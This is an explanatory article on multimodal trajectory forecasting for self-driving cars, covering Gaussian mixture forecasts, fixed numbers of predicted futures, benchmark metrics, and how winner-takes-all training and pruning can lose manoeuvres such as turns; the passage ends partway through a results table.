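# Multimodal trajectory prediction for autonomous driving and the limits of a fixed number of predicted futures

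## What a trajectory forecaster predicts

Trajectory forecasting is the part of self-driving software that estimates where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. These road users (cars, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians) are called agents, and the self-driving car making the estimates is called the ego vehicle. Some researchers call the task motion prediction or behaviour prediction.

### Between perception and planning

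In the classic design, the software works in stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects and tracks each one over time. The forecaster extends each track into the future. The planner then chooses a path and speed for the ego vehicle. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the forecast motions as constraints on that choice. For example, a forecast that a car will turn across the ego vehicle's lane rules out some plans.

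Newer systems separate these stages less clearly. UniAD, an end-to-end system reviewed in *Not All Agents Matter* (2026), combines perception, prediction and planning in a single network. According to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction*, though, competitive end-to-end systems typically keep motion prediction as an explicit intermediate task.

A forecaster normally works from three kinds of input:

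- the agent's recent motion, meaning its position, speed and heading over the last few seconds, which the tracker supplies;
- a map with lanes, crossings and often the state of the traffic lights;
- the recent motion of the agent's neighbours.

The movement of neighbouring vehicles can indicate what an agent will do before its own track does. Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications*, give the example of a traffic jam in which the second vehicle ahead of an agent starts to accelerate. The agent will probably speed up soon, although its own track doesn't show it yet. They also warn that perception errors carry over into the forecast. A parked van can hide the vehicle that explains an agent's next move. If perception labels an ambulance as an ordinary car, the forecaster lacks the information that explains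 why other vehicles are pulling over.

A trajectory forecaster outputs a series of future positions, seen from above, at regular time intervals. Public benchmarks use prediction horizons of 3 to 8 seconds. Over shorter horizons, a car's position depends largely on its current motion, because it cannot change course instantly. The driver's choices matter more over longer horizons.

### Why one trajectory is not enough

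A car that slows down as it reaches a junction, with its wheels still straight, may be about to turn left or right, and its past motion fits both. Researchers call such a situation multimodal, meaning that it has several possible futures. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word often refers to combining several kinds of sensor.

*Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018), from Uber's self-driving group, was an early demonstration of the problem. The team collected 240 hours of manual driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix. They trained a neural network to predict each agent's movement 6 seconds ahead from its speed, acceleration and rate of turn, together with an overhead picture of the 60-by-60-metre area around it. The design let them vary the number of trajectories the network predicted and compare the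 results at the same junction.

With one output, the network predicted a path roughly midway between going straight and turning right. Suppose half the cars at a junction end up 30 metres straight ahead, and the other half 20 metres ahead and 20 metres to the right. The average endpoint is 25 metres ahead and 10 metres to the right, which may well be on the pavement. A network that must give one prediction, and is penalised for its distance from the actual outcome, tends to predict a compromise like this, even though no driver would choose it.

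With two outputs, the network separated the straight path from the right turn. With three, it added a left turn, with a lower probability. With four, it split the straight path into a fast version and a slow one.

The networks with several outputs also had lower average errors, though these figures deserve some caution. Six seconds ahead, the average error was 4.14 metres with one output, 2.72 with two, 2.31 with three and 2.51 with four. Cui and colleagues discarded trajectories with a probability under 0.2 and scored the closest of the rest, so some of the improvement comes just from having more tries. Also, about 95% of the test cases were cars going roughly straight, and on right turns the three-output network was still 5.42 metres off. The pictures of the junction are better evidence than the averages because they show what the single output got wrong.

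The survey *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) found that forecasting several trajectories has since become the default in almost all studies.

### The mixture formula

A common way to write down a forecast with several trajectories is as a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\left(y_t;\ \mu_{k,t},\ \Sigma_{k,t}\right)$$

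In words:

- $x$ is everything the forecaster has to go on: tracks, map and neighbours.
- $y$ is one possible future for the agent, made up of its positions $y_1$ to $y_T$ at each of $T$ time steps. The left-hand side, $p(y \mid x)$, is how likely the forecast makes that future, given $x$.
- $K$ is the number of components, which designers normally fix before the system meets any scene.
- $\pi_k$ is the probability of component $k$. The $K$ probabilities add up to 1.
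- $\mu_{k,t}$ is the position where component $k$ places the agent at step $t$. Joined up from first step to last, these positions are the trajectory that appears as a line on a map.
- $\Sigma_{k,t}$ is a two-by-two matrix that describes the spread around that position. One can picture it as an ellipse. A long, thin ellipse lying along a lane means that the lane is fairly certain and the speed is not.
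- $\mathcal{N}$ is the two-dimensional bell curve, highest at $\mu_{k,t}$ and falling away at a rate that $\Sigma_{k,t}$ sets.

The formula multiplies the bell curves over all the time steps of one component, then adds up the components, weighted by their probabilities. Within a component, the product treats the car's deviation from the forecast at one step as independent of its deviation at the next, but a car that is a metre ahead of the forecast now will probably still be ahead half a second later. Huang and colleagues note that drawing each position separately from such a forecast can therefore produce unrealistic paths.

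Many forecasters output only trajectories and their probabilities, without the spread. For each trajectory, the network that Cui and colleagues recommended output 60 positions with two coordinates each, plus one probability, so a forecast with three trajectories had 363 numbers per agent.

A mode is something the agent might really do, such as turning right or giving way, while a component is a slot in the output with its own $\pi$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The formula does not require components to correspond to modes. In the junction scene from 2018, the two-output network had no component for the left turn, although a car could have turned left there, and the four-output network used two components for going straight. When Cui and colleagues trained a Gaussian mixture with two components for comparison, it was off by 4.18 metres at 6 seconds, no better than the single trajectory. They attributed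 this to mode collapse, in which only one component gives usable predictions, so the model in effect predicts a single future. $K$ is therefore an upper limit on the number of modes the trajectories can represent, and the actual number may be much smaller.

### Separate and joint forecasts

The forecast described so far covers one agent, but a busy street has dozens, and their futures depend on each other. Ideally the software would estimate the probability of every combination of their futures. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that researchers seldom did this in the work they reviewed because the full calculation can be intractable. Many instead ignored the dependence between futures and predicted one vehicle at a time. These separate forecasts, also called marginal forecasts, can still use the neighbours' past motion as input, but they don't link one agent's future to another's.

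Separate and joint forecasts can differ when two cars arrive together at a gap wide enough for one. In this example, either car A goes and B waits, or B goes and A waits, with equal probability. Separate forecasts correctly give each car a 50% chance of going and a 50% chance of waiting. Multiplying these probabilities gives four combinations at 25% each, including two that won't happen, one where the cars collide and one where both wait. A joint forecast covers both cars at once and puts 50% on each of the two outcomes that can occur.

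Separate forecasts can be combined afterwards. Six trajectories for each of two agents give 36 pairs, and Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, kept the six pairs with the highest product of probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities is the step that goes wrong at the gap. The team also trained a basic network to forecast agents separately and jointly, and tested both versions on interacting vehicles. Three seconds ahead, the two were equally accurate, with an average error of 0.65 metres for the best pair of trajectories. Over 8 seconds, joint training reduced the error from 4.16 to 3.81 metres. The gain is modest, and it comes from an experiment the team calls preliminary, on a network without map input. But it appears, as expected, at the longer range, where the agents have had time to react to each other.

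### Three public datasets

Most published results are based on a few datasets of recorded driving. Each dataset provides the first seconds of a scene as input, and the organisers compare the forecast with what the agent did next.

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, holds more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six US cities. To find these scenes, Ettinger and colleagues searched a far larger store of recordings for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. Of Waymo's two tasks, *Motion Prediction* requires separate forecasts of up to eight agents, and *Interaction Prediction* requires joint forecasts of two.

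*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), from a team at the former self-driving company Argo AI, contains 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds each. The team also drew its scenarios from six US cities and deliberately favoured unusual or difficult motion.

The third dataset, nuScenes, is older and smaller. nuTonomy, later Motional, released it in full in 2019, with 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a dataset for many tasks, including object detection, forecasting and planning. Its annotators labelled two frames per second, compared with ten in the other two datasets. The table's numbers of trajectories for nuScenes come from HyperAI's *Trajectory Prediction On Nuscenes*, a copy of the results list.

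| Dataset and task | Past supplied | Horizon | Number of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, separate | 1 s | 8 s | up to 6 for each agent |
| Waymo, joint | 1 s | 8 s | up to 6 joint futures for a pair |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | scored with 1 and with 6 |
| nuScenes | 2 s | 6 s | scored with 5 and with 10 |

Two of these datasets, Waymo and Argoverse 2, consist of scenes chosen for their difficulty. An error rate on either is therefore not the error rate on an ordinary drive, which is mostly cars going straight at a steady speed.

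### How benchmarks measure the error

Three measures appear in nearly every paper. All of them begin with the distance in metres between a predicted position and the recorded one.

**minADE**, the minimum average displacement error, takes the average distance over all time steps for each trajectory, then keeps the smallest of these averages. In the notation of the mixture formula, with $y_t$ now standing for the recorded position:

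$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert y_t - \mu_{k,t} \rVert$$

**minFDE**, the minimum final displacement error, does the same with the last time step alone: $\min_k \lVert y_T - \mu_{k,T} \rVert$.

**Miss rate** is the share of test cases in which no trajectory on the list comes close enough to what the agent did. For Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues count a trajectory as close enough if it ends within 2.0 metres of the recorded endpoint.

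In this invented example, a forecaster has predicted three trajectories for a car that turns right at a junction. To keep the arithmetic short, the table includes checks at only three moments.

| Trajectory | Probability | Error at 2 s | Error at 4 s | Error at 6 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.6 | 1.0 m | 5.0 m | 15.0 m | 7.0 m |
| Tight right turn | 0.3 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 1.5 m |
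| Wide right turn | 0.1 | 2.0 m | 2.8 m | 1.8 m | 2.2 m |

The tight turn gives a minADE of 1.5 metres, and the wide turn gives a minFDE of 1.8 metres. The minFDE is below 2.0 metres, so the case counts as a hit under the Argoverse 2 rule. Without the wide turn, the best endpoint would be 2.5 metres off and the case would be a miss, even though the list would still contain a right turn. The trajectory with the highest probability ended 15 metres from the car but did not affect any of the three scores, because they ignore probabilities and cannot get worse as the list gets longer.

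The length of the list makes a large difference to the score. The winner of the 2022 Argoverse 2 challenge had a miss rate of 60% when the organisers scored one trajectory and 19% when they scored six.

Waymo defines a miss more elaborately, with separate limits for sideways error, which may put a car in the wrong lane, and for error along the direction of travel, which usually means the predicted speed was wrong. At 3 seconds the limits are 1 metre sideways and 2 metres lengthwise, and at 8 seconds they are 3 and 6 metres. These figures apply to agents that start out faster than 11 metres per second, about 40 km/h. The limits shrink for slower agents, to half these values below 1.4 metres per second, a walking pace. Because the definitions differ, miss rates from Waymo and Argoverse 2 are not comparable, even when both are computed with six trajectories.

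In the joint task, Waymo counts a hit only if one joint future places both agents within the limits. If one car's path is right only in the first joint future and the other car's path is right only in the second, the forecast is a miss.

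## Where the number of futures is fixed

Most designers choose K when they design the network, so the model predicts the same number of futures on an empty road as at a crowded junction. Depending on the design, each component starts from a template path, a complete trajectory, a place on the map or a set of learned numbers.

### Preset anchors

In *MultiPath*, Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019) described a Waymo forecaster that starts from template paths called anchors. Before training, the team shifted and rotated recorded trajectories so that they all began at the same point and faced the same way, then sorted them into K groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each group supplied one anchor, and the anchors did not change afterwards.

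For each agent, the network estimates how probable each anchor is and how far to move it to suit the scene. In the notation of the mixture formula:

$$\mu_{k,t} = a_{k,t} + d_{k,t}(x)$$

Here $a_{k,t}$ is the position of anchor $k$ at step $t$, which is the same in every scene, and $d_{k,t}(x)$ is a correction that depends on the tracks and the map. The probability $\pi_k$ and the spread $\Sigma_{k,t}$ also depend on $x$. The correction can therefore bend a right-turn anchor to follow a particular corner, and the anchor's probability can drop almost to zero where there is no road on the right. But if the set has sixteen anchors, the network can't add another.

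The anchors reflect the roads in the training data. Chai and colleagues recorded their data in North America, so the U-turns among their anchors are mostly to the left. On some datasets, k-means produced many near-duplicate anchors because most agents move in one of a few common ways, so the team spaced the anchors evenly instead. For drone footage of a university campus, they used straight paths in 16 directions and four lengths, plus one anchor for standing still.

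The number of anchors needed varies between experiments. Chai and colleagues tried up to 128 and got the best results with 64, in a version of the network that did not learn spreads. *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (2020) reports gains well beyond 64. On the first Argoverse dataset, the miss rate for MultiPath's five most probable trajectories was 56% with 16 anchors, 41% with 64, and 32% with both 682 and 1,571. With more anchors, one of them usually lies closer to the true path, so the network has smaller corrections to learn.

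More recently, Li, Balaci and colleagues (2026) used data to choose K in *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization*. They grouped the driving in a simulated town into 6, 10, 12 and 15 clusters and found that 12 gave the clearest separation. Their method therefore predicts 12 trajectories, one per cluster, in every scene, even for a car on a straight road with no exits. Each predicted trajectory is a weighted average of recorded ones, and the team acknowledges that the method may poorly represent behaviour that differs from the training data.

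### Fixed sets of complete trajectories

CoverNet, from nuTonomy, uses complete trajectories as its components. The network only assigns a probability to each one, much as an image classifier chooses between labels, and learns no corrections to them. Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues (*CoverNet*, 2019) built the set from 20,000 recorded trajectories. Their algorithm repeatedly picked the trajectory that was close to the most uncovered trajectories, until every recorded trajectory was close to one in the set. If "close" means within 2 metres at every moment for 6 seconds, the set needs roughly 2,000 trajectories.

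In this basic version, the scene changes only the probabilities. A parked car and a car moving at 50 km/h get the same 2,000 candidate trajectories, and most of them suit neither. A second version therefore runs a preset list of acceleration and turning commands through a simple vehicle model, starting from the agent's current speed. The trajectories now differ between agents, but their number always equals the number of commands on the list.

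The table shows how often one of the five most probable trajectories stayed within 2 metres of the real one for the full 6 seconds. The tolerance is the distance the team counted as "close" when building the set.

| Trajectory set | Size, nuScenes | Hits, nuScenes | Size, Singapore data | Hits, Singapore data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 8 m tolerance | 64 | 8% | 64 | 6% |
| Fixed, 3 m tolerance | 844 | 23% | 747 | 33% |
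| Fixed, 2 m tolerance | 2,206 | 24% | 1,937 | 57% |
| Adapted to speed, 3 m tolerance | 357 | 33% | 342 | 52% |

On nuScenes, a set of 357 trajectories suited to the agent's speed did better than a fixed set of 2,206 chosen without regard to speed. On nuTonomy's own recordings from Singapore, which had about 30 times as many training examples, the largest fixed set did slightly better. Phan-Minh and colleagues suspect that nuScenes is too small to train models properly with the larger sets.

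In 43% of cases, none of the network's five top-ranked trajectories closely matched what the car did. The full set of 1,937 trajectories covers nearly everything a car in Singapore might do, to within 2 metres, so most of these misses probably occurred because the network ranked a close match sixth or lower.

### Goal points and learned queries

Some forecasting models predict a car's destination first, because it determines much of the route. Zhou, Hu and colleagues explain in *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) that TNT and DenseTNT score a pool of candidate goal points and then complete a trajectory to the goals they select. The candidates come from the area around the agent, so they depend more on the scene than preset anchors do. A wide junction, for example, produces different candidates from a single lane. The final list of predictions still has a preset length, and it cannot include a destination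 missing from the pool. Zhou and colleagues note that these methods depend heavily on how well they sample the goals.

MTR, Wayformer and QCNet belong to a newer group that uses learned queries, which are lists of numbers that the network adjusts during training. The network combines each query with its encoding of the scene and turns the result into one trajectory and a score. Designers don't have to assign each query a maneuver in advance, so the same query may produce a right turn at one junction and a slow approach at the next.

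MultiPath's successor, *MultiPath++* (2021), similarly replaced the preset anchors with learned ones, each tied to one output trajectory, because most preset anchors fit any given scene badly and received a low probability.

A query-based model predicts a fixed number of trajectories, though the trajectories themselves can vary widely. The queries are part of the trained network, so a designer who wants eight trajectories instead of six normally has to add two queries and retrain the network.

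### From 64 components to three

The planner rarely receives all K components. With 64 anchors, MultiPath predicts 64 trajectories for each agent, and Chai and colleagues scored the 5, 10 or 15 most probable. Entrants to the Waymo or Argoverse 2 benchmarks must reduce the output of such a network to six trajectories, by selecting or merging them. Zhou and colleagues ran QCNet with six queries, so their version doesn't need this step.

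Zhou and colleagues say that many industrial systems reduce the number of predicted trajectories again before planning, to no more than three per agent. They mention this in a single sentence, without naming a company or citing a source, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

Their experiments give an idea of how much the miss rate rises when a model predicts three trajectories instead of six. They trained QCNet once with six queries and once with three, and tested both versions on Waymo's validation scenes. The miss rate was 12.5% with six and 20.1% with three. For their own forecaster, ModeSeq, which generates its trajectories one after another, it rose from 12.1% to 19.7%. Keeping only the top three of six trajectories could do worse than these networks, which were trained to predict three, because the top three may be much alike.

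In this invented example, a forecaster has five trajectories for a car at a junction:

- straight on at normal speed, with a probability of 0.40;
- straight on, slower, 0.25;
- straight on, faster, 0.15;
- right turn, 0.12;
- left turn across the ego vehicle's path, 0.08.

The network has predicted trajectories in all three directions. If the software keeps the three most probable, the planner receives only trajectories in which the car goes straight on. K was large enough to include the left turn, but M, the number of trajectories kept, was too small to retain it.

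### Why designers fix K

The number of futures is fixed partly because the last layer of a neural network has a set number of outputs. For each anchor, MultiPath outputs one score and, at each of 30 time steps, two numbers for the position and three for the ellipse around it. With 16 anchors, that makes 2,416 numbers per agent. Graphics processors are also fastest when every example in a batch has the same shape, and a list of varying length would need padding or special handling.

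Chai and colleagues also argue that forecasts should be repeatable. The main alternative at the time was to draw any number of random samples from a generative model. The same scene could then give different forecasts on different runs, which they considered a drawback in a safety-critical system. It was also hard to know how many samples were needed to capture a rare event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

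Speed is only a limited reason to restrict the number of predicted futures, at least for short lists. QCNet took 63 milliseconds with three queries and 69 with six, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. ModeSeq's time rose from 86 to 143 milliseconds because it generates trajectories one after another. Zhou and colleagues also built a parallel version, which takes about 48 milliseconds per scene.

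Benchmarks also encourage models to predict a fixed number of futures. Their error measures favour longer lists of predicted futures, so the organisers cap the length, and research teams competing for a place on the leaderboard have a strong incentive to design for exactly that number.

The planner's computation grows quickly when it considers agents together. Eight agents with three trajectories each have 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations of futures. With six trajectories each, they have 1,679,616. A planner can avoid this by checking each agent separately, but it then ignores how their movements depend on each other. Zhou and colleagues instead predict six joint futures for the whole group.

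Adding outputs can make a forecast worse. Phan-Minh and colleagues rebuilt the anchor-free network of Cui and colleagues and tested it on nuScenes with 3, 16 and 64 outputs. The average error of the best of the top five trajectories was 2.93 metres with 3 outputs, 3.32 with 16 and 3.24 with 64. Because of how such a network is trained, adding outputs does not by itself widen the range of futures it predicts.

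### Eight noise components in MeanFuser

A similar limit appears in a planner for the ego vehicle. *MeanFuser* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) presents a generative model that turns random noise into a driving path in one step. Many such models draw their noise from a single bell curve, but this one draws it from several, each fitted to one cluster of recorded drives, and produces one candidate path from each. A final module then selects or combines the candidates to produce the path the car follows.

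The team tried four settings for the number of noise components on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark. It scores plans out of 100, based on collisions, staying on the road, safety margins, comfort and progress.

| Noise components | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 89.0 |
| 16 | 88.8 |
| 32 | 88.5 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline beyond eight components to a shortage of data. Training corrects only the component nearest to the recorded drive, so with 32 components each is trained on fewer examples. This explanation is plausible, but the scores differ by only 0.6 points and the team reports only one score for each setting. The result shows that more components did not help, but it is not strong evidence that eight is the right number.

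Another of their experiments kept the number of candidates at 16 and changed only the noise. With ordinary noise, every candidate was well away from the expert driver's path in 40.6% of scenes. With the clustered noise, this fell to 18.5%. So the starting noise can greatly change how much the same number of candidates covers.

These results concern the options of the ego vehicle, which needs only one good path. A forecast of another driver has to include whatever that driver might do, so eight options may be plenty for planning the ego vehicle's path but too few for predicting another driver's.

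### A Bayesian mixture with K set by hand

Some models have names that suggest they determine the number of components themselves. In a textbook variational Bayesian mixture, the user sets a generous maximum, and fitting can shrink the weights of components that the data do not support, so the number in use depends on the fit.

*PhysVarMix* (Li and Westerlund, 2025) forecasts the ego vehicle's path, as MeanFuser does. Its prediction stage is a "variational Bayesian mixture model", but Li and Westerlund chose K = 6 themselves and report no experiments that vary it. The last layer outputs six average paths of 15 steps, with three numbers per step. "Variational" here refers to a random variable that adds variety to the predictions.

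The training penalty even discourages switching components off. One of its terms measures how far the six weights are from being equal. It is zero when each weight is one sixth, and about 1.79 (the natural logarithm of 6) when one component has all the weight. The team multiplies this term by 0.01, so it gently pushes the model towards using all six components in every scene.

The step that picks the final trajectories also always returns six. It discards candidates that end within 1.4 metres of one already chosen. If fewer than six remain, the software fills the list with copies of the most probable ones.

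### Is K only an upper limit?

One could object that fixing K does little harm, because K is only a maximum. The model can assign unneeded components a probability near zero. If there are more behaviours than components, one component can have a spread wide enough to cover several.

Near-zero probabilities solve the problem of a K that is too large, and MultiPath relies on them in every scene. They don't help when K is too small, because there are no spare components. Li and Westerlund's penalty discourages near-zero probabilities, and Wang and colleagues rule them out by giving all their noise components the same fixed weight.

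A wide spread is better, but how much it helps depends on which part of the forecast the planner uses. Suppose a car ahead will move 3 metres to the left or 3 metres to the right, with equal probability, and the forecaster has only one component to cover both outcomes. The best-fitting bell curve is centred midway between the two positions, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The ego vehicle plans to drive through the strip of road 2 to 4 metres to the right.

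- The true probability that the other car will be in the strip is 50%.
- A planner that uses the whole bell curve calculates 16%.
- A planner that reads only the central trajectory places the car 2 metres from the edge of the strip, and treats the strip as empty.

The wide component therefore gives a planner some warning, but too little, and only if the planner uses the spread. Chai and colleagues designed MultiPath for such uses, including calculating the risk of a collision in a given area. But when they need a list of trajectories, they take the central one from each anchor. CoverNet has no spreads. Zhou and colleagues describe a forecast as trajectories with confidence scores, and consider the ranking of those scores sufficient for planning. A planner that works from such a list cannot tell a wide component from a narrow one.

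MultiPath's results are consistent with this. The version with learned spreads used 16 anchors, and the version without them used 64. The best of the ten most probable trajectories had an average error of 0.61 metres with learned spreads and 0.48 metres without. The spreads did not make up for having fewer anchors, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of the spreads from that of the number of anchors.

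A cautious planner could treat the whole spread as occupied. In the example, if it allowed for two standard deviations on either side of the centre, it would rule out 12 metres of road, including the middle, where the other car will not be.

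## Training on one recorded future and pruning the candidates

A forecaster has to output several futures, but each recording in its training data contains only one. If a car turned right at a junction, nothing in the recording shows that it could also have gone straight on. To show both outcomes, a dataset would need two scenes with identical inputs. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (Makansi, Ilg and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is very unlikely when the inputs are detailed, so the network has to combine evidence from scenes that are merely similar.

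Whether the forecast ends up with a component for each behaviour depends largely on how training shares out each recorded future among the components.

### Why likelihood training collapses modes

The textbook way to train a mixture is to make the recorded futures as likely as possible, by minimising $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Gradient descent does this through many small corrections. The size of the correction to each component depends on its responsibility for the recorded future:

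$$r_k = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k(y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\, p_j(y)}$$

Here $p_k(y)$, the product of bell curves in the mixture formula, is the likelihood of the recorded future under component $k$ alone. The responsibilities add up to 1. A component with a responsibility of 0.3 gets 30% of the correction it would get if it were the only component.

In this invented example, half the cars end up 0 metres to the right and half end up 10 metres to the right. The forecast has two equally probable components, A and B. Early in training, A is centred at 4.9 metres and B at 5.1, each with a standard deviation of 5 metres.

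- For a car that ended at 10 metres, A has a responsibility of 0.49 and B of 0.51.
- For a car that ended at 0 metres, A has 0.51 and B has 0.49.
- The best position for A is the average endpoint, weighted by these responsibilities: 0.49 × 10 + 0.51 × 0 = 4.9 metres.

Component A is already in the middle, and its best standard deviation is still 5 metres because it covers cars about 5 metres away on both sides. Training has almost nothing left to correct, so both components can stay in the middle for a long time, on a path that no car took. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the general result, in which the model predicts nearly the same trajectory in every component.

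Collapse can also start when one component fits the early examples slightly better than the others. Its probability rises, which increases its responsibility for later examples, and the other components then receive smaller and smaller corrections.

Makansi and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by training the mixture network's positions first, then its spreads, then everything together, but it still collapsed often. On drone footage of the Stanford campus, they measured how far a forecast's other modes lay from its main one, where a higher score means more distinct modes. The ordinary mixture scored 2.36 and their own two-stage method scored 4.35.

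Collapse also occurs in newer systems and in models that are not mixtures. *PRISM* (2026) presents an end-to-end driving planner that samples its plans from a learned distribution. Repeated samples gave nearly identical trajectories, although the planner's accuracy had improved.

### Winner-takes-all training

Most current forecasters avoid this kind of collapse with winner-takes-all training. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (2024) describes it as two steps. The network first computes all K predictions, and training then corrects only the one with the smallest error. For a mixture forecast, the loss on one example is:

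$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WTA}} = -\log \pi_{k^*} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \mathcal{N}\left(y_t;\ \mu_{k^*,t},\ \Sigma_{k^*,t}\right), \qquad k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert \mu_k - y \rVert$$

The winner, $k^*$, is the component whose trajectory is closest to the recorded one. The first term raises the winner's probability, and the second moves its trajectory towards the recorded future and adjusts its spread.

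The following table shows one update, with each trajectory reduced to its endpoint in metres ahead and metres to the right. The recorded car turned right and ended at (20, 20). The update moves the winner a tenth of the way to the recorded endpoint and uses the same step size, 0.1, for the scores that determine the probabilities.

| Component | Endpoint before | Distance to recorded endpoint | Endpoint after | Probability before | Probability after |
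|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | (30, 0) | 22.4 m | (30, 0) | 0.500 | 0.479 |
| Wide right turn | (22, 12) | 8.2 m | (21.8, 12.8) | 0.300 | 0.324 |
| Left turn | (20, −18) | 38.0 m | (20, −18) | 0.200 | 0.197 |

Likelihood training could have pulled all three endpoints to the right if their spreads were wide. Here the left turn stays where it is, ready for the next recording in which a car turns left. Only its probability falls slightly. (In a real network the components share most of their layers, so a correction to one also shifts the others a little.)

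Designers define "closest" in different ways. Chai and colleagues compare the recorded future with MultiPath's fixed anchors, so the closest anchor for each example stays the same throughout training. In networks without preset anchors, the closest candidate can change as the predictions change. *CogDrive* (2025) compares endpoints, while *Recall to Predict* (2026) compares whole trajectories.

In joint forecasting, training has to select one predicted future for the whole group of agents. *SRefiner* (2025) averages the error over all agents in each joint future and corrects only the one with the lowest average. If that future is right about car A but wrong about car B, training corrects its path for B, even if another joint future already predicted B's path correctly.

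### Why the loss behaves like K-means

Wu and colleagues argue that winner-takes-all training makes the predicted trajectories behave like the cluster centres in K-means, even though the forecast still has the form of a Gaussian mixture.

Their derivation starts by separating the loss into its probability term and its trajectory term. If the spread stays fixed, the negative logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance, scaled by the spread, plus a constant. Over all training examples, and leaving out constants, the trajectory term becomes:

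$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in C_k} \left(y_i - \mu_k\right)^{\top} \Sigma_k^{-1} \left(y_i - \mu_k\right)$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of examples that component $k$ won, and $y_i$ is the recorded future in example $i$, with all its time steps in one long list. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to $\mu_k$ is zero, which gives:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i \in C_k} y_i$$

$N_k$ is the number of examples in $C_k$. Each trajectory therefore ends up at the average of the recorded futures closest to it. K-means follows the same rule. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its points. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) contrasts K-means, which assigns a point to a centre with a value of 0 or 1, with mixture fitting, where responsibilities can take any value in between.

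The derivation leaves out the scene, $x$. A real network predicts different trajectories in every scene and is trained on one recorded future for each, so it averages only approximately, across scenes it treats as similar. The result is best read as what training tends towards.

By the same reasoning, minimising the first term of the loss gives $\pi_k = N_k / N$, where $N$ is the total number of examples. So $\pi_k$ is the share of futures that fall closest to trajectory $k$. Even an accurate $\pi_k$ can mislead anyone who reads it as the probability of a manoeuvre, because one manoeuvre may be split among many trajectories.

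Wu and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane drawn from three clusters. A mixture trained by gradient descent collapsed. Winner-takes-all training covered all three clusters but split them into pieces, as K-means did. Keeping only the three most probable components then left one true cluster with no representative.

### Over-segmentation

Splitting one behaviour among many components is called over-segmentation. It happens when there are more components than behaviours, because adding a centre inside a large cluster still reduces the squared distance. At an ordinary junction, a 64-component forecaster has many more components than there are possible turns. In a Wayformer forecast that Wu and colleagues plotted, the 64 trajectories formed a handful of bundles.

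Over-segmentation does no harm while all the components remain available, but it can mislead software that keeps only the most probable ones. Suppose a car goes straight on with a probability of 0.6 and turns right with a probability of 0.4. Training has divided the two behaviours like this:

| Behaviour | True probability | Components | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 |
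| Right turn | 0.4 | 10 | 0.04 |

The six most probable components all go straight on, so keeping only those six removes the right turn, and the planner never receives a manoeuvre that the car will make four times in ten. The network gave the turn the correct total probability, and K was large enough. The turn was lost because its endpoints were more varied, so training spread its probability over more components, leaving each with a smaller share.

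If the right turn had only three components, each would have a probability of 0.13 and all three would be kept. Whether pruning keeps a manoeuvre can therefore depend on how many components training happened to assign to it.

### Starved components

Winner-takes-all training can also leave some components unused. A component that starts far from every recorded future never wins, so training never corrects its trajectory.

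Makansi and colleagues illustrated a case with eight components and three recorded futures. One component matched one future. Another was the closest to both of the other futures and settled between them, matching neither. The remaining six were never the closest to any future.

Chai and colleagues found something similar in a simulated three-way junction, where the true probabilities of the branches were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. They trained a network to predict five free trajectories, correcting only the one closest to the recorded future. In five attempts with four learning rates, only one or two trajectories remained active each time. MultiPath, with three fixed anchors, recovered all three branches and their probabilities.

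Later work weakens the case for fixed anchors. On Waymo data, *MultiPath++* had a miss rate of 44% with learned anchors and 58% with fixed ones. The paper suggests that richer inputs, a better network and larger training batches may have prevented the earlier collapse, but does not test these separately.

A common precaution against starvation is to train many more components than the final forecast needs. Even if most of 64 components starve or duplicate each other, enough useful ones may remain. The designer then has to reduce 64 trajectories to five or six, and over-segmentation causes problems at this step.

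### Annealed winner-takes-all

Another approach, relaxed winner-takes-all, gives the losing components a small share of every correction during training. This trains components that would otherwise go untrained, but it also pulls them towards the average of all the futures. Makansi and colleagues found that the forecast then puts probability in the middle, where no recorded future lies.

"Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks" proposes *evolving* winner-takes-all training, which at first corrects every component, then only the half closest to the recorded future, then the closest quarter, until it corrects only the closest one. The paper tests this method on a simulated crossing with a car and a pedestrian, where the true distribution of outcomes is known.

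| Training method | Error of the closest prediction | Distance from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 6.96 | 3.94 |
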